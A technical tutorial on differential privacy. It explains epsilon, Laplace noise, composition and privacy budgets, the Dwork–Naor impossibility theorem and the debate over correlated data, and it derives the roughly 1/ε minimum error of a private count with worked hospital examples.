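# Why differential privacy costs accuracy: the one-over-epsilon lower bound and its consequences for learning

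## What does epsilon promise, and how is error counted?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what the publication reveals about any one of them. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, calling it "indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested the present name, which appeared in print the same year. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the tables of the 2020 census, its most prominent deployment so far according to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025). Companies have also deployed it, and researchers use it to train machine-learning models on sensitive data.

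Whoever holds the data protects privacy by adding random noise before publishing, so the published figures are wrong by some amount. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy and larger errors. For the simplest statistic, a count of people, the usual method is wrong by about 1/ε people.

Exact counts can reveal facts about one person, even when each count covers thousands of people. Dwork and Roth (2014) give an example in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Suppose someone asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait. Refusing to answer suspicious pairs of questions is a poor defence, because a refusal can itself reveal the secret and because detecting such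 pairs can be computationally infeasible. Adding random noise works better, because a difference of one person no longer stands out when each answer is off by ten or so.

### Neighbouring datasets and the definition

A record is one person's data, and a dataset is a collection of n records. The data universe, X, is the set of all values a record could take. A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and publishes an output, such as a number, a table or a trained model. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record.

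A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The inequality holds in both directions because x and x′ can be swapped. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices, so the guarantee doesn't depend on where the data came from or what an attacker already knows. It holds even against an attacker who knows every record but one. A mechanism without randomness can satisfy the definition only by ignoring the data and publishing the same output every time.

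"Differ in one person's record" has two readings. Under replacement, one record changes value and the dataset size n stays fixed and public. Under addition and removal, one dataset has an extra record, so the size must also be protected. These are also called "bounded" and "unbounded" differential privacy, respectively (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, 2025). Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with parameter ε under addition and removal has parameter at most 2ε under replacement.

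A factor of two rarely matters in theorems about rates of growth, but it can matter for a person's privacy. Addition and removal hides whether Alice is in the data. If everyone knows that she took part and the secret is her diagnosis, the relevant definition is replacement, which compares her real record with a different one. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models trained with differential privacy by swapping a chosen record for another and trying to tell from the trained model which of the two had been used. The attacks extracted more information than the addition-and-removal epsilon allows, but no more than the replacement epsilon allows. Most software libraries for private training report the addition-and-removal epsilon, so someone who wants to protect attributes or labels can easily overestimate the protection.

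### Reading the number

One person's record can change the probability of anything that follows from the publication by a factor of at most e^ε. *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009) gives the example of an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover someone. If the chance of refusal would be 1% without that person's record, then with it the chance is at most 1.11% at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.72% at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the bound permits a near-certain refusal.

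The attacker can also be seen as running a statistical test to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. As Sarwate and colleagues explain, pure differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the test's two error rates. If a is the false alarm rate and b is the missed detection rate, then e^ε·a + b ≥ 1 and a + e^ε·b ≥ 1 for every test. The table shows what this allows an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms. It also shows, using Bayes' rule, how confident an attacker can become after starting out undecided between the two datasets.

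| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% | 73.1% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.996% | 99.995% |

These are upper bounds, so a given mechanism may leak less. But at ε = 10, the definition alone guarantees almost no privacy. Dwork and Smith had in mind values such as 0.01, 0.1, ln 2 (about 0.69) or ln 3 (about 1.1), and regarded the choice of ε as essentially a social question.

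The guarantee compares the results with and without a person's record, not what an attacker believes before and after the results are published. For example, a study that links smoking to cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker took part.

### The weaker definition, with delta

Approximate differential privacy, written (ε, δ), adds a small allowance to the same inequality:

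Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, this is the original definition, called pure differential privacy. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as the whole dataset being published. δ must therefore be far smaller than 1/n. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes someone every time it runs. Allowing δ > 0 lets a curator use Gaussian noise and a more favourable way of adding up privacy losses, both of which reduce error when there are many questions.

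### Counting queries and Laplace noise

A counting query is the question of how many records satisfy a given property: how many patients have diabetes, how many are over sixty and smoke. The amount of noise it needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the true answer. For a function f with a single number as its answer,

Δ = max |f(x) − f(x′)| over all neighbouring x and x′.

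A count has sensitivity 1 under either notion of neighbours, since one person either satisfies the property or does not. A histogram sorts people into separate bins and counts each bin. Adding or removing a person changes one bin by 1, while replacing a person can lower one bin by 1 and raise another by 1. Summed over the bins, the sensitivity is therefore 1 under addition and removal and 2 under replacement, however many bins there are. Sensitivity depends on the question, not on the particular dataset, and it does not grow with n.

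The Laplace mechanism, from the 2006 paper, publishes the true answer plus a random number Y from the Laplace distribution with scale λ = Δ/ε. This distribution has two exponential tails that meet in a peak at zero, with density

h(y) = (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ).

The proof that the result is private takes three lines. Fix neighbouring datasets x and x′ and a possible output t. The mechanism outputs t when the noise equals t − f(x) on the one dataset and t − f(x′) on the other, so the ratio of the two densities is

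h(t − f(x)) / h(t − f(x′)) = exp( (|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|) / λ ).

By the triangle inequality, the difference in the exponent is at most |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^(Δ/λ) = e^ε at every t, and integrating the densities over any set S of outputs gives the inequality in the definition. This works because moving a distance Δ along the exponential curve changes its height by a factor of at most e^ε, no matter how far out one starts. A Gaussian curve falls by ever larger factors over the same distance as one moves into its tails, so the ratio is unbounded and Gaussian noise needs a delta.

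Suppose a hospital has a dataset of 1,000 patients, of whom 130 have diabetes, and publishes that count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The sensitivity is 1, so the noise has scale 10. *Differential Privacy I* (Smith and Ullman, 2021) gives the formulas for the resulting error. The mean absolute value of the noise equals its scale, here 10 patients, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, about 14. The probability that the noise exceeds s times the scale in magnitude is e^(−s), so the error is above 23 patients one time in ten and above 46 one time in a hundred. The hospital might publish 124 or 141, or occasionally 160. If one more patient had diabetes, making the true count 131, an output of 141 would be e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times as likely, and no output's probability would rise by a larger factor.

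The Laplace mechanism's error would be 10 patients whether the dataset held a hundred or a million. This is an advantage of the mechanism, since the definition of differential privacy doesn't set the size of the error. Randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in the 1960s, also satisfies the definition. Each patient reports the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite otherwise, and the analyst corrects the total for the expected number of false reports. Nobody has to trust a central curator, but the noise from a thousand separately randomised answers adds up. By the formula that Smith and Ullman give, the typical error at ε = 0.1 is about 316 patients out of 1,000, against 14 for the Laplace mechanism on the same measure. Under pure differential privacy, no method can improve on the Laplace mechanism by more than a constant factor.

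### Post-processing, groups and budgets

Most of the later arguments rely on three consequences of the definition. The simplest, post-processing, is that nothing computed from a private output without going back to the data can weaken the guarantee. Suppose an analyst applies a function g to the published output. The result lies in a given set exactly when the original output lies in the set of values that g maps there, and the inequality already covers every set of outputs. If g is randomized, the same argument applies to each of its possible random choices. The hospital may therefore round its noisy count to a whole number, or replace a negative count with zero, without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who combines the count with a voter roll or a newspaper archive, because that is post-processing too.

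Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several. Let x and x′ differ in m records, and change those records one at a time, which gives a chain x = x₀, x₁, …, x_m = x′ in which each dataset is a neighbour of the next. Every step multiplies the probability of an output set by at most e^ε, so

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0.1, a family of five has a joint factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and a group of ten has the factor 2.72 that a single person has at ε = 1. The protection weakens as the group grows, as it must if the output is to reveal anything about the population. Wu (2021) points out in *Properties of Differential Privacy* that if epsilon is much smaller than 1/n, even replacing all n records barely changes the output distribution, so the mechanism nearly ignores its input. With 1,000 patients and ε = 0.0001, a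 hospital where everyone has diabetes and one where nobody has it would produce any given result with probabilities within 11% of each other. Under approximate privacy, delta also grows with the group size m, to at most m·e^(mε)·δ in Vadhan's version, so the guarantee becomes empty once m exceeds roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

When the same data is used repeatedly, the epsilons add up, as do any deltas. This is called basic composition. If one mechanism runs with parameter ε₁ and another runs with parameter ε₂ and fresh randomness, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities. Switching to a neighbouring dataset multiplies the first probability by at most e^(ε₁) and the second by at most e^(ε₂), so it multiplies their product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The argument still holds when the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. It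 also holds across organisations. If two hospitals hold a patient's record and each publishes at ε, the patient has a guarantee of 2ε against someone who reads both publications.

This is the origin of the privacy budget, a phrase Dwork and colleagues already used in 2006. A curator fixes a total epsilon in advance, subtracts the epsilon of each release, and stops answering when the next release would exceed what is left. In the journal version of the paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) prove that this stopping rule keeps the whole exchange ε-differentially private, even if nobody knows in advance how many questions there will be. Without a budget, an analyst could ask for the diabetes count a hundred times at ε = 0.1 and average the replies, which would shrink the typical error from 14 patients to 1.4. Those hundred releases add up to ε = 10, which gives little protection, as the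 table above shows.

A privacy budget must cover every statistic released. The hospital can publish ten different counts at a total of ε = 0.1 by giving each a share of 0.01, and the noise on each then has scale 100. In general, k counts with equal shares each carry noise of scale k/ε. Analyzing counts jointly sometimes requires much less noise. Fifty separate counts of patients by home state would need noise of scale 50/ε under basic composition, but together they form a histogram whose sensitivity is only 2 under replacement, so noise of scale 2/ε is enough.

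### From people to fractions

Some papers measure error in people and others as a fraction of the dataset, so the same theorem looks different on the two scales. Vadhan, for example, defines a counting query as the proportion of records with a given property. One record can change this proportion by at most 1/n, so the sensitivity is 1/n and the Laplace noise has scale 1/(εn). Dividing by n converts an error in people to a fraction, usually written α, so 1/ε becomes 1/(εn) and k/ε becomes k/(εn). This conversion assumes that n is public. Under addition and removal, n is itself a private count, and a curator who wants to divide by it must use part of the privacy budget to obtain a noisy version.

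At ε = 0.1, an error of ten people is 1% of the 1,000 patients, but it would be 10% of a dataset of 100 and 0.001% of a dataset of a million. For a fixed epsilon, the fractional error therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, while the error in people stays the same. Solving α = 1/(εn) for n gives the sample complexity, n = 1/(αε), which is the number of records needed for a given accuracy. Estimating a proportion to within 1% at ε = 0.1 takes about 1,000 records, and halving either the error or epsilon doubles that number.

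## Can a useful database reveal nothing new about anyone?

Differential privacy compares what can happen with a person's record and without it. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius formulated a more ambitious goal, that nobody should know more about any individual after a publication than before. By his definition, a disclosure occurs whenever a published statistic lets someone determine a person's attribute more accurately than they could without it. This applies even if the person did not contribute to the statistic, and the attacker may combine the statistic with any other information.

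Dalenius did not expect statistical offices to reach this goal. He called the elimination of disclosure "not operationally feasible", as Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) recount in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that the goal is impossible. The proof was joint work with Moni Naor, and Dwork and Naor (2010) gave a fuller version in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. They show that if a database teaches its users something they could not have predicted, then some piece of outside information is harmless alone but reveals a secret when combined with the database's answers.

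### The height example

Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but doesn't know that average. This reveals little about her height. If the database gives the average as 66 inches, the attacker learns that she is 64 inches tall.

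Deleting Terry Gross's record would not protect her, because the attack works even if she was never in the database. Adding a little noise would not protect her either, because if the published average is off by a hundredth of an inch, the attacker's estimate of her height is off by the same amount. The curator could hide her height only by making the average too inaccurate to be worth publishing.

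Cryptography achieves a goal very close to the one that fails here, which Dwork found remarkable. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message can learn nothing about its content that they could not have learned without seeing it. This works because the intended recipient has a decryption key and the eavesdropper does not. A statistical database has no such key, and the attacker is one of its users, who reads the same answers as everyone else.

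### What the theorem states

In the formal version, the dataset comes from a publicly known probability distribution D, which represents all the background knowledge people have before they receive any hints about the particular dataset. The utility vector w is a string of bits that answers questions about the dataset. Users want these answers from the mechanism and cannot predict them from D.

A privacy breach is any string that a fixed program, the breach decider, accepts as a breach for the given dataset. Dwork and Naor leave the choice of program open, so the string might be one patient's diagnosis or a list of names. A source of auxiliary information takes the whole dataset as input and outputs a hint, z. Two parties receive the hint and try to produce a breach. The adversary also has access to the mechanism's output, while the simulator has no access to the data. The adversary's advantage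 is its probability of success minus the simulator's. An advantage near 1 means that the hint almost always leads to a breach when combined with the mechanism's output, but almost never does without it.

When users learn all of w, the theorem needs three assumptions:

1. The min-entropy of w is at least 3ℓ + 2·log₂(1/η), where ℓ is the length of the secret in bits.
2. With probability at least 1 − γ, the dataset has a privacy breach of length ℓ.
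3. Anyone who uses the mechanism without a hint produces a breach with probability at most μ.

Min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. If the most likely value has probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p), so at 80 bits the best guess succeeds with probability 2^(−80). The symbol η is the error of a randomness extractor, a tool used in the proof. Dwork and Naor write it as ε, but it is unrelated to the privacy parameter. The first assumption expresses usefulness, since people learn nothing from answers they can already predict. The other two exclude datasets with no secret to protect and mechanisms that reveal the secret on their own.

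Under these assumptions, every mechanism and every breach decider have a source and an adversary whose advantage over any simulator is at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^(−ℓ)).

The same source and adversary work for every distribution D that meets the assumptions.

### The construction

The source encrypts the secret with a key that only users of the database can compute. It uses a one-time pad, which combines the secret y with the key, a random string r of the same length, by XOR (written ⊕). XOR gives 1 where the two strings differ and 0 where they agree. If y = 1011 and r = 0110, then y ⊕ r = 1101, and applying XOR with r again returns 1011. To someone who knows nothing about r, 1101 is equally likely whatever the secret is.

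The utility vector w cannot serve as the pad directly, because its bits may be far from uniform. For example, the answer to "Do most patients have diabetes?" is almost always no. A strong randomness extractor, Ext, turns a long, unevenly distributed string into a shorter, almost uniform one. It also takes a random seed s, which in the standard construction selects a hash function to apply to w. Even someone who knows the seed cannot tell the result from truly random bits with an advantage above η.

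The source then does the following:

1. It finds a secret y of ℓ bits in the dataset.
2. It computes the utility vector w.
3. It chooses a random seed s and computes r = Ext(w, s), which has ℓ bits.
4. It hands out the hint z = (s, y ⊕ r).

The adversary learns w from the mechanism, computes r from w and s, and applies XOR to recover y. This succeeds whenever a secret exists, which happens with probability at least 1 − γ. The simulator has the seed but not w, so r looks random to it and the hint is almost independent of the secret. Its chance of success is therefore at most μ + η + 2^(−ℓ), barely more than without the hint. Subtracting this bound from 1 − γ gives the advantage in the theorem.

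The height example has the same structure, with subtraction in place of XOR. The average corresponds to r, and the hint "two inches shorter" is the difference between the secret and the average.

The first assumption asks for more min-entropy than the extractor needs. Extracting ℓ bits with error η takes ℓ + 2·log₂(1/η) bits of min-entropy. But w and y come from the same dataset, and knowing y might make w easier to guess. Suppose that, with probability above 2^(−ℓ), knowing y left w with less min-entropy than the extractor needs. Then someone with no access to the data could guess w by first picking y at random, which is right with probability 2^(−ℓ), and then naming the most likely w for that y. The overall chance of success would exceed

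2^(−ℓ) · 2^(−ℓ) · 2^(−(ℓ + 2·log₂(1/η))) = 2^(−(3ℓ + 2·log₂(1/η))),

which contradicts the assumption. So enough min-entropy remains, except with probability 2^(−ℓ). In the 2006 version Dwork simply assumed that w stays hard to guess once the secret is known.

For example, a 20-bit secret can encode any six-digit number. With an extractor error of 2^(−10), or about 0.001, the utility vector needs 3·20 + 2·10 = 80 bits of min-entropy. Ten independent counts supply that much if each count takes any given value with probability at most 1/256. At least 40 of the 80 bits almost certainly remain once the secret is known. The extractor loses 20 of these and turns the other 20 into the pad. With γ = μ = 0.01, the adversary succeeds with probability at least 0.99 and the simulator with probability at most about 0.011, so the advantage is about 0.98.

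### Noisy answers

So far the adversary and the source have used the same w. If the mechanism adds noise, the adversary sees an approximation w″ that the source cannot predict. Hashing two slightly different strings generally gives unrelated results, so the adversary would compute the wrong pad.

Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which cryptographers developed to make keys from fingerprints and other measurements that vary between readings. Its first procedure takes a string w′ and produces an almost uniform string r and a public string p. Its second procedure recovers the same r from p and any string that differs from w′ in at most t positions. A fuzzy extractor can be built from an error-correcting code, a set of strings so far apart that flipping a few bits never turns one into another. The first procedure picks a random codeword, derives r from the random bits used to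 pick it, and sets p to the XOR of w′ and the codeword. Someone with a string close to w′ can XOR it with p to get the codeword with a few errors, then correct the errors and recover r.

The source runs the mechanism itself to obtain an approximation w′, and releases p and y ⊕ r. Suppose w has 1,000 bits and the mechanism always outputs at least 950 of them correctly. Then w′ and w″ each differ from w in at most 50 positions and from each other in at most 100, so a fuzzy extractor with t = 100 is enough.

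The public string p could leak information about the data, so the source computes it from w′, never from the true w. The mechanism could have published w′ anyway, so the third assumption already limits what anyone can learn from it. This requires a stronger first assumption: the min-entropy of the noisy vector must be at least 3ℓ plus the length of p. The formula for the advantage stays the same. Dwork and Naor add that the proof works for mechanisms that are accurate only with a certain probability, which matters for Laplace noise because it is unbounded.

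The theorem therefore applies to useful differentially private mechanisms too, as Tschantz and colleagues point out. Adding more noise defeats the attack only once users can no longer learn enough about w from the answers. The theorem contains no privacy parameter and no rate such as 1/ε, and it sets no minimum error for a published count, so the 1/ε bound needs a different proof.

### Is the hint too contrived to matter?

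Nobody is likely to leak a random seed and an encrypted diagnosis by accident. Dwork and Naor grant that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and they warn against concluding that research on limiting disclosure is pointless, but they answer that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Dalenius's goal must hold against every possible attacker, so a single successful attacker, however artificial, is enough to show that it can't be met. The theorem does not show how often ordinary outside information does similar harm. If the source can find the secret efficiently, the attack is also computationally feasible, because the rest only requires running the mechanism and acting as an ordinary user.

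*Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) generalises the height example to hints of the form "if the output is o, then the secret is true". For the hospital, this might be "if the count is 130, then Alice has diabetes". This hint is simpler than the one-time pad, and as a logical statement it rules out very little. But listeners who know that the source always picks the actual count and always tells the truth about Alice can work out her diagnosis from the hint alone. The one-time pad avoids this because its hint stays uninformative even to someone who knows exactly how the source produced it.

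*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) restates the theorem informally and bases its proof sketch on an attacker who knows every record except one. This is another shortcut, and it loses part of the result because differential privacy already limits what such an attacker can learn about the last record. The original proof covers differentially private answers, and it needs no knowledge of individual records beyond the hint.

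Milder versions of the height example occur in practice. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes a test that guesses that each respondent belongs to the majority race or ethnicity in their census block. The guess was right about 75% of the time. Under Dalenius's definition, this is a disclosure whenever the census figures improve the guess. The paper calls it a "non-attack" because the Census Bureau intends people to be able to infer the majority in each block.

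### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a simpler impossibility theorem that needs neither a hint nor an extractor. It shows that privacy guarantees meant to hold regardless of how the data were generated rule out almost all useful answers.

For any useful mechanism, there must be two datasets that an observer can reliably distinguish from the mechanism's output. These datasets differ in at least one record, say Alice's. Suppose the real dataset is one of these two, each with probability 1/2, and an attacker knows this. Before the output is published, the attacker can only guess which of two values Alice's record has, but the output makes the attacker almost certain.

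Differential privacy does not prevent an attacker from inferring whether Alice has a condition when her status is correlated with other patients'. Suppose it is equally likely that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have the condition and Alice does not, or that 200 have it and she does. The hospital publishes the count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which has scale 10. An attacker who guesses 200 when the published number exceeds 150, and 100 otherwise, is wrong only if the noise exceeds 50 in the wrong direction. This happens with probability e^(−5)/2, or about 0.34%, so the attacker's chance of being right about Alice rises from 50% to 99.66%.

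This is consistent with the 52.5% limit on an attacker's confidence at ε = 0.1, because that limit applies only to neighbouring datasets. The two possible datasets here differ in at least 100 records, so group privacy allows the probability of an output to differ between them by a factor of e^10 or more. Withdrawing Alice's record makes almost no difference to the attacker's accuracy. The possible counts become 100 and 199, and with the threshold moved to 149.5, the attacker is right 99.65% of the time.

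To rule out such inferences for every population, a mechanism would have to satisfy what Kifer and Machanavajjhala call free-lunch privacy. This requires the probability of any output to differ by at most a factor of e^ε between any two datasets of the same size, however many records they differ in. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, the sensitivity of a count is then 1,000 instead of 1, so the Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has scale 10,000.

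*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this result differs from the Dwork–Naor theorem. Dwork and Naor allow a single distribution that everyone knows, and the hint causes the privacy breach. Kifer and Machanavajjhala need no hint, but they require privacy under all distributions at once.

They also used their theorem to criticise descriptions of differential privacy, particularly the claim that it makes no assumptions about how the data arose. In their view, a privacy definition should hide all evidence that a person took part in the process behind the data. That person's record contains all of this evidence only if the records are independent. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who then connect. Deleting Bob's account and his connections leaves the link between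 Alice and Charlie, which would not exist without him.

### What should a guarantee protect?

Dwork responded to the impossibility theorem by replacing the absolute goal with a relative one, an idea that she and Naor credit to Dwork and Frank McSherry. Differential privacy defines this participation guarantee by comparing the output with and without a person's record. Terry Gross's height may still be disclosed, but her joining the database adds little to that risk.

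In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith also state the guarantee in terms of an attacker's beliefs. They compare two sets of conclusions an attacker might draw from the same output, one when the mechanism used Alice's record and one when it did not. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) gives a bound of e^ε − 1 on the distance between the two, whatever else the attacker knows. At ε = 0.1, the probability the attacker assigns to any statement can therefore differ by at most about 0.105. Both sets of conclusions come after publication, so the bound is consistent with the jump from 50% to 99.66%.

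Critics answer that people expect more than this from something called privacy. In 2016 Changchang Liu, Supriyo Chakraborty and Prateek Mittal attacked differentially private answers computed from data on Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. According to Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, they could infer a user's sensitive location by using that user's social relationships. They concluded that differential privacy's guarantee assumes independent records, and that when records are correlated, it adds too little noise to limit such inferences.

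McSherry rejected the second conclusion in two blog posts the same year. The inequality in the definition holds for any dataset, correlated or not. Correlation can break a stronger guarantee, but that guarantee was never part of the definition. McSherry distinguished between secrets that come from you, meaning data you hand over, and secrets about you, which others may be able to work out without your data. He argued that differential privacy protects secrets that come from you, and that a right to block all inferences of secrets about you would prevent people from using data and doing science.

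Tschantz and colleagues trace the dispute to the difference between correlation and causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes influence both of their answers, so the result can reflect her condition twice. Changing her genes could therefore change the output's probabilities by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Changing only the answer she submits changes them by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever her relationship to the other participants. Differential privacy limits this causal effect of the submitted record without any assumption about independence, but a limit on what the output reveals about Ada requires such an assumption.

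Saeidian and colleagues measure leakage as the factor by which an output can raise an attacker's probability of correctly guessing any fact about a record. A mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if and only if this factor is at most e^ε for every record under every distribution in which the records are independent. When records are correlated, an ε-differentially private mechanism can leak almost as much about one record as publishing that record outright.

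The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which inferences violate privacy. If every gain in knowledge about a person counts as a violation, as the critics hold, then the discovery that smoking causes cancer violates the privacy of every smoker. Kifer and his co-authors make this objection themselves in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) and call the comparison of beliefs before and after publication "problematic". Experts in differential privacy and cryptography took the same side a year earlier in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply to a critical paper on the 2020 census.

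The participation guarantee also doesn't limit what a model can infer about people. Tschantz and colleagues consider a neural network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If they had trained it with differential privacy, each participant's photograph would have made little difference to the result, but anyone could still have applied the model to a stranger's photograph. Because each photograph mattered so little, refusing to take part would have protected nobody, and a person worried about the model would have had to persuade others to refuse as well.

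Saeidian and colleagues instead propose that a mechanism may disclose facts that someone who knows the population could predict, such as an average over many people, but must protect facts that remain hard to guess even then, such as one person's record. They note that the Dwork–Naor proof requires the secret to have less min-entropy than the utility vector. So if the published answers are predictable from the population, any secret the proof extracts from them is predictable too. On this view, publishing an accurate average does not violate Terry Gross's privacy, because someone who knew the distribution of women's heights could have worked out her height from the hint alone.

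This redefines disclosure but does not refute the theorem. Most users consult a database because they do not already know the population, so her height is new information to them. The proposal also requires the curator to specify a set of distributions that includes the true one. Saeidian and colleagues count a fact as disclosed only if an output can make an attacker certain of it or bring the attacker arbitrarily close to certainty. By that standard, the noisy hospital count discloses nothing about Alice, even though the attacker is right about her 99.66% of the time. Their leakage measure does reflect the change, since her probability of having the condition can nearly double.

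## Why must a private count be wrong by about one over epsilon?

Group privacy alone implies a minimum error for a published count. Ullman (2017) summarizes the method in *Packing Lower Bounds* as finding datasets that are close together but have true answers that are far apart. Privacy requires a mechanism to produce similar outputs on these datasets, but accuracy requires different outputs. Two datasets are enough for a single count, and using many datasets gives stronger bounds when there are many questions.

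### The proof

Let x be the dataset of the hospital with 1,000 patients, 130 of whom have diabetes. Let x′ be the same dataset with m patients' records changed from no diabetes to diabetes. The two datasets differ in m records, and their true counts are 130 and 130 + m. Suppose that, on each dataset, an ε-differentially private mechanism M publishes a count whose error is below m/2 with probability at least p.

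1. Let G be the set of answers less than m/2 away from 130, and G′ the set of answers less than m/2 away from 130 + m. The two sets do not overlap, because no number can be less than m/2 away from both of two numbers that are m apart.
2. On x, the answer falls in G with probability at least p. It therefore falls in G′ with probability at most 1 − p.
3. On x′, the answer falls in G′ with probability at least p. By group privacy, switching from x′ to x can shrink this probability by a factor of at most e^(mε). So on x, the answer falls in G′ with probability at least p·e^(−mε).
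4. Steps 2 and 3 bound the same probability from above and below, so

p · e^(−mε) ≤ 1 − p, and therefore m ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ε.

A private mechanism that usually answers "about 150" when the true count is about 150 must sometimes give the same answer when the true count is 130, an error of about 20.

At ε = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the formula requires m ≥ ln(9)/0.1 ≈ 21.97, so m = 21 is too small. With 151 diabetics in x′, an accurate mechanism must answer within 10.5 of 151 at least 90% of the time. On x it must then give such an answer at least 0.9·e^(−2.1) ≈ 11% of the time, but to be accurate on x it can do so at most 10% of the time. So no mechanism with ε = 0.1 can keep its error below 10.5 people with 90% probability on both datasets. The Laplace mechanism achieves an error of 23 people at that probability. At 99% probability, the lower bound is 22.5 people and the Laplace mechanism achieves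 46.

Part of this gap arises because the proof counts only errors toward the other dataset's count, while Laplace noise produces errors in both directions. Adding a third dataset whose count is m below 130 doubles the left side of the inequality and raises the bound from 10.5 to 14.

The bound is trivial at p = 1/2, since a mechanism that ignores the data and flips a fair coin between 130 and 151 is perfectly private and exactly right half the time on each dataset. The proof also works when neighboring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, in which case x′ has m extra patients with diabetes instead of m altered records.

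### The mean error

The same two datasets also give a lower bound on the average error. Let P(t) and Q(t) be the probabilities that M publishes the answer t on x and on x′, or the densities if the answers are continuous. The overlap of the two distributions is

ω = Σ min(P(t), Q(t)), summed over all answers t.

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common.

Any answer t has an error of |t − 130| on x and |t − 130 − m| on x′, and these add up to at least m. On each dataset, M publishes t with probability at least min(P(t), Q(t)). So t contributes at least m·min(P(t), Q(t)) to the sum of the two mean errors, and adding up over all t gives

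mean error on x + mean error on x′ ≥ m·ω.

Privacy keeps the overlap from being small. Let A be the set of answers that are more likely on x than on x′, and let u and v be the probabilities that the answer falls in A on x and on x′. Inside A the smaller of the two probabilities is Q, and outside it is P, so ω = v + (1 − u). Group privacy gives two inequalities, u ≤ e^(mε)·v and 1 − v ≤ e^(mε)·(1 − u). Their left sides add up to 2 − ω and their right sides to e^(mε)·ω, so

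ω ≥ 2 / (1 + e^(mε)).

The larger of the two mean errors is at least half their sum. The worst-case mean error of any ε-differentially private count is therefore at least

m / (1 + e^(mε)).

This holds for every m up to the number of records that can change, so we can choose the m that gives the strongest bound. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1.

| Records changed, m | Smallest possible overlap | Lower bound on the worst-case mean error |
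|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.48 people |
| 5 | 76% | 1.89 people |
| 13 | 43% | 2.78 people |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.42 people |
| 100 | 0.009% | 0.005 people |

If m is 1, the mechanism's output hardly distinguishes the datasets, but confusing them causes an error of only one person. If m is 100, confusing them would cause a large error, but the privacy guarantee allows the output to distinguish them almost every time. The strongest bound, about 0.28/ε, is at m ≈ 1.28/ε, where the datasets are still easy to confuse but their counts differ substantially. At ε = 0.1, this bound is 2.78 people, and the Laplace mechanism's mean error is 10, which is 3.6 times as large. In the probability form, the best m is ln(p/(1 − p))/ε, which is 2.2/ε for p = 90% and 4.6/ε for p = 99%.

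In *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy*, Asi and Duchi (2020) prove a similar bound for any statistic and any loss that grows with the distance from the truth. For the mean error of a count, their formula gives (m/2)/(1 + e^(mε)), half the bound derived here. They conclude that the unavoidable error should generally be about as large as the change in the true answer when 1/ε records change, which for a count is 1/ε people.

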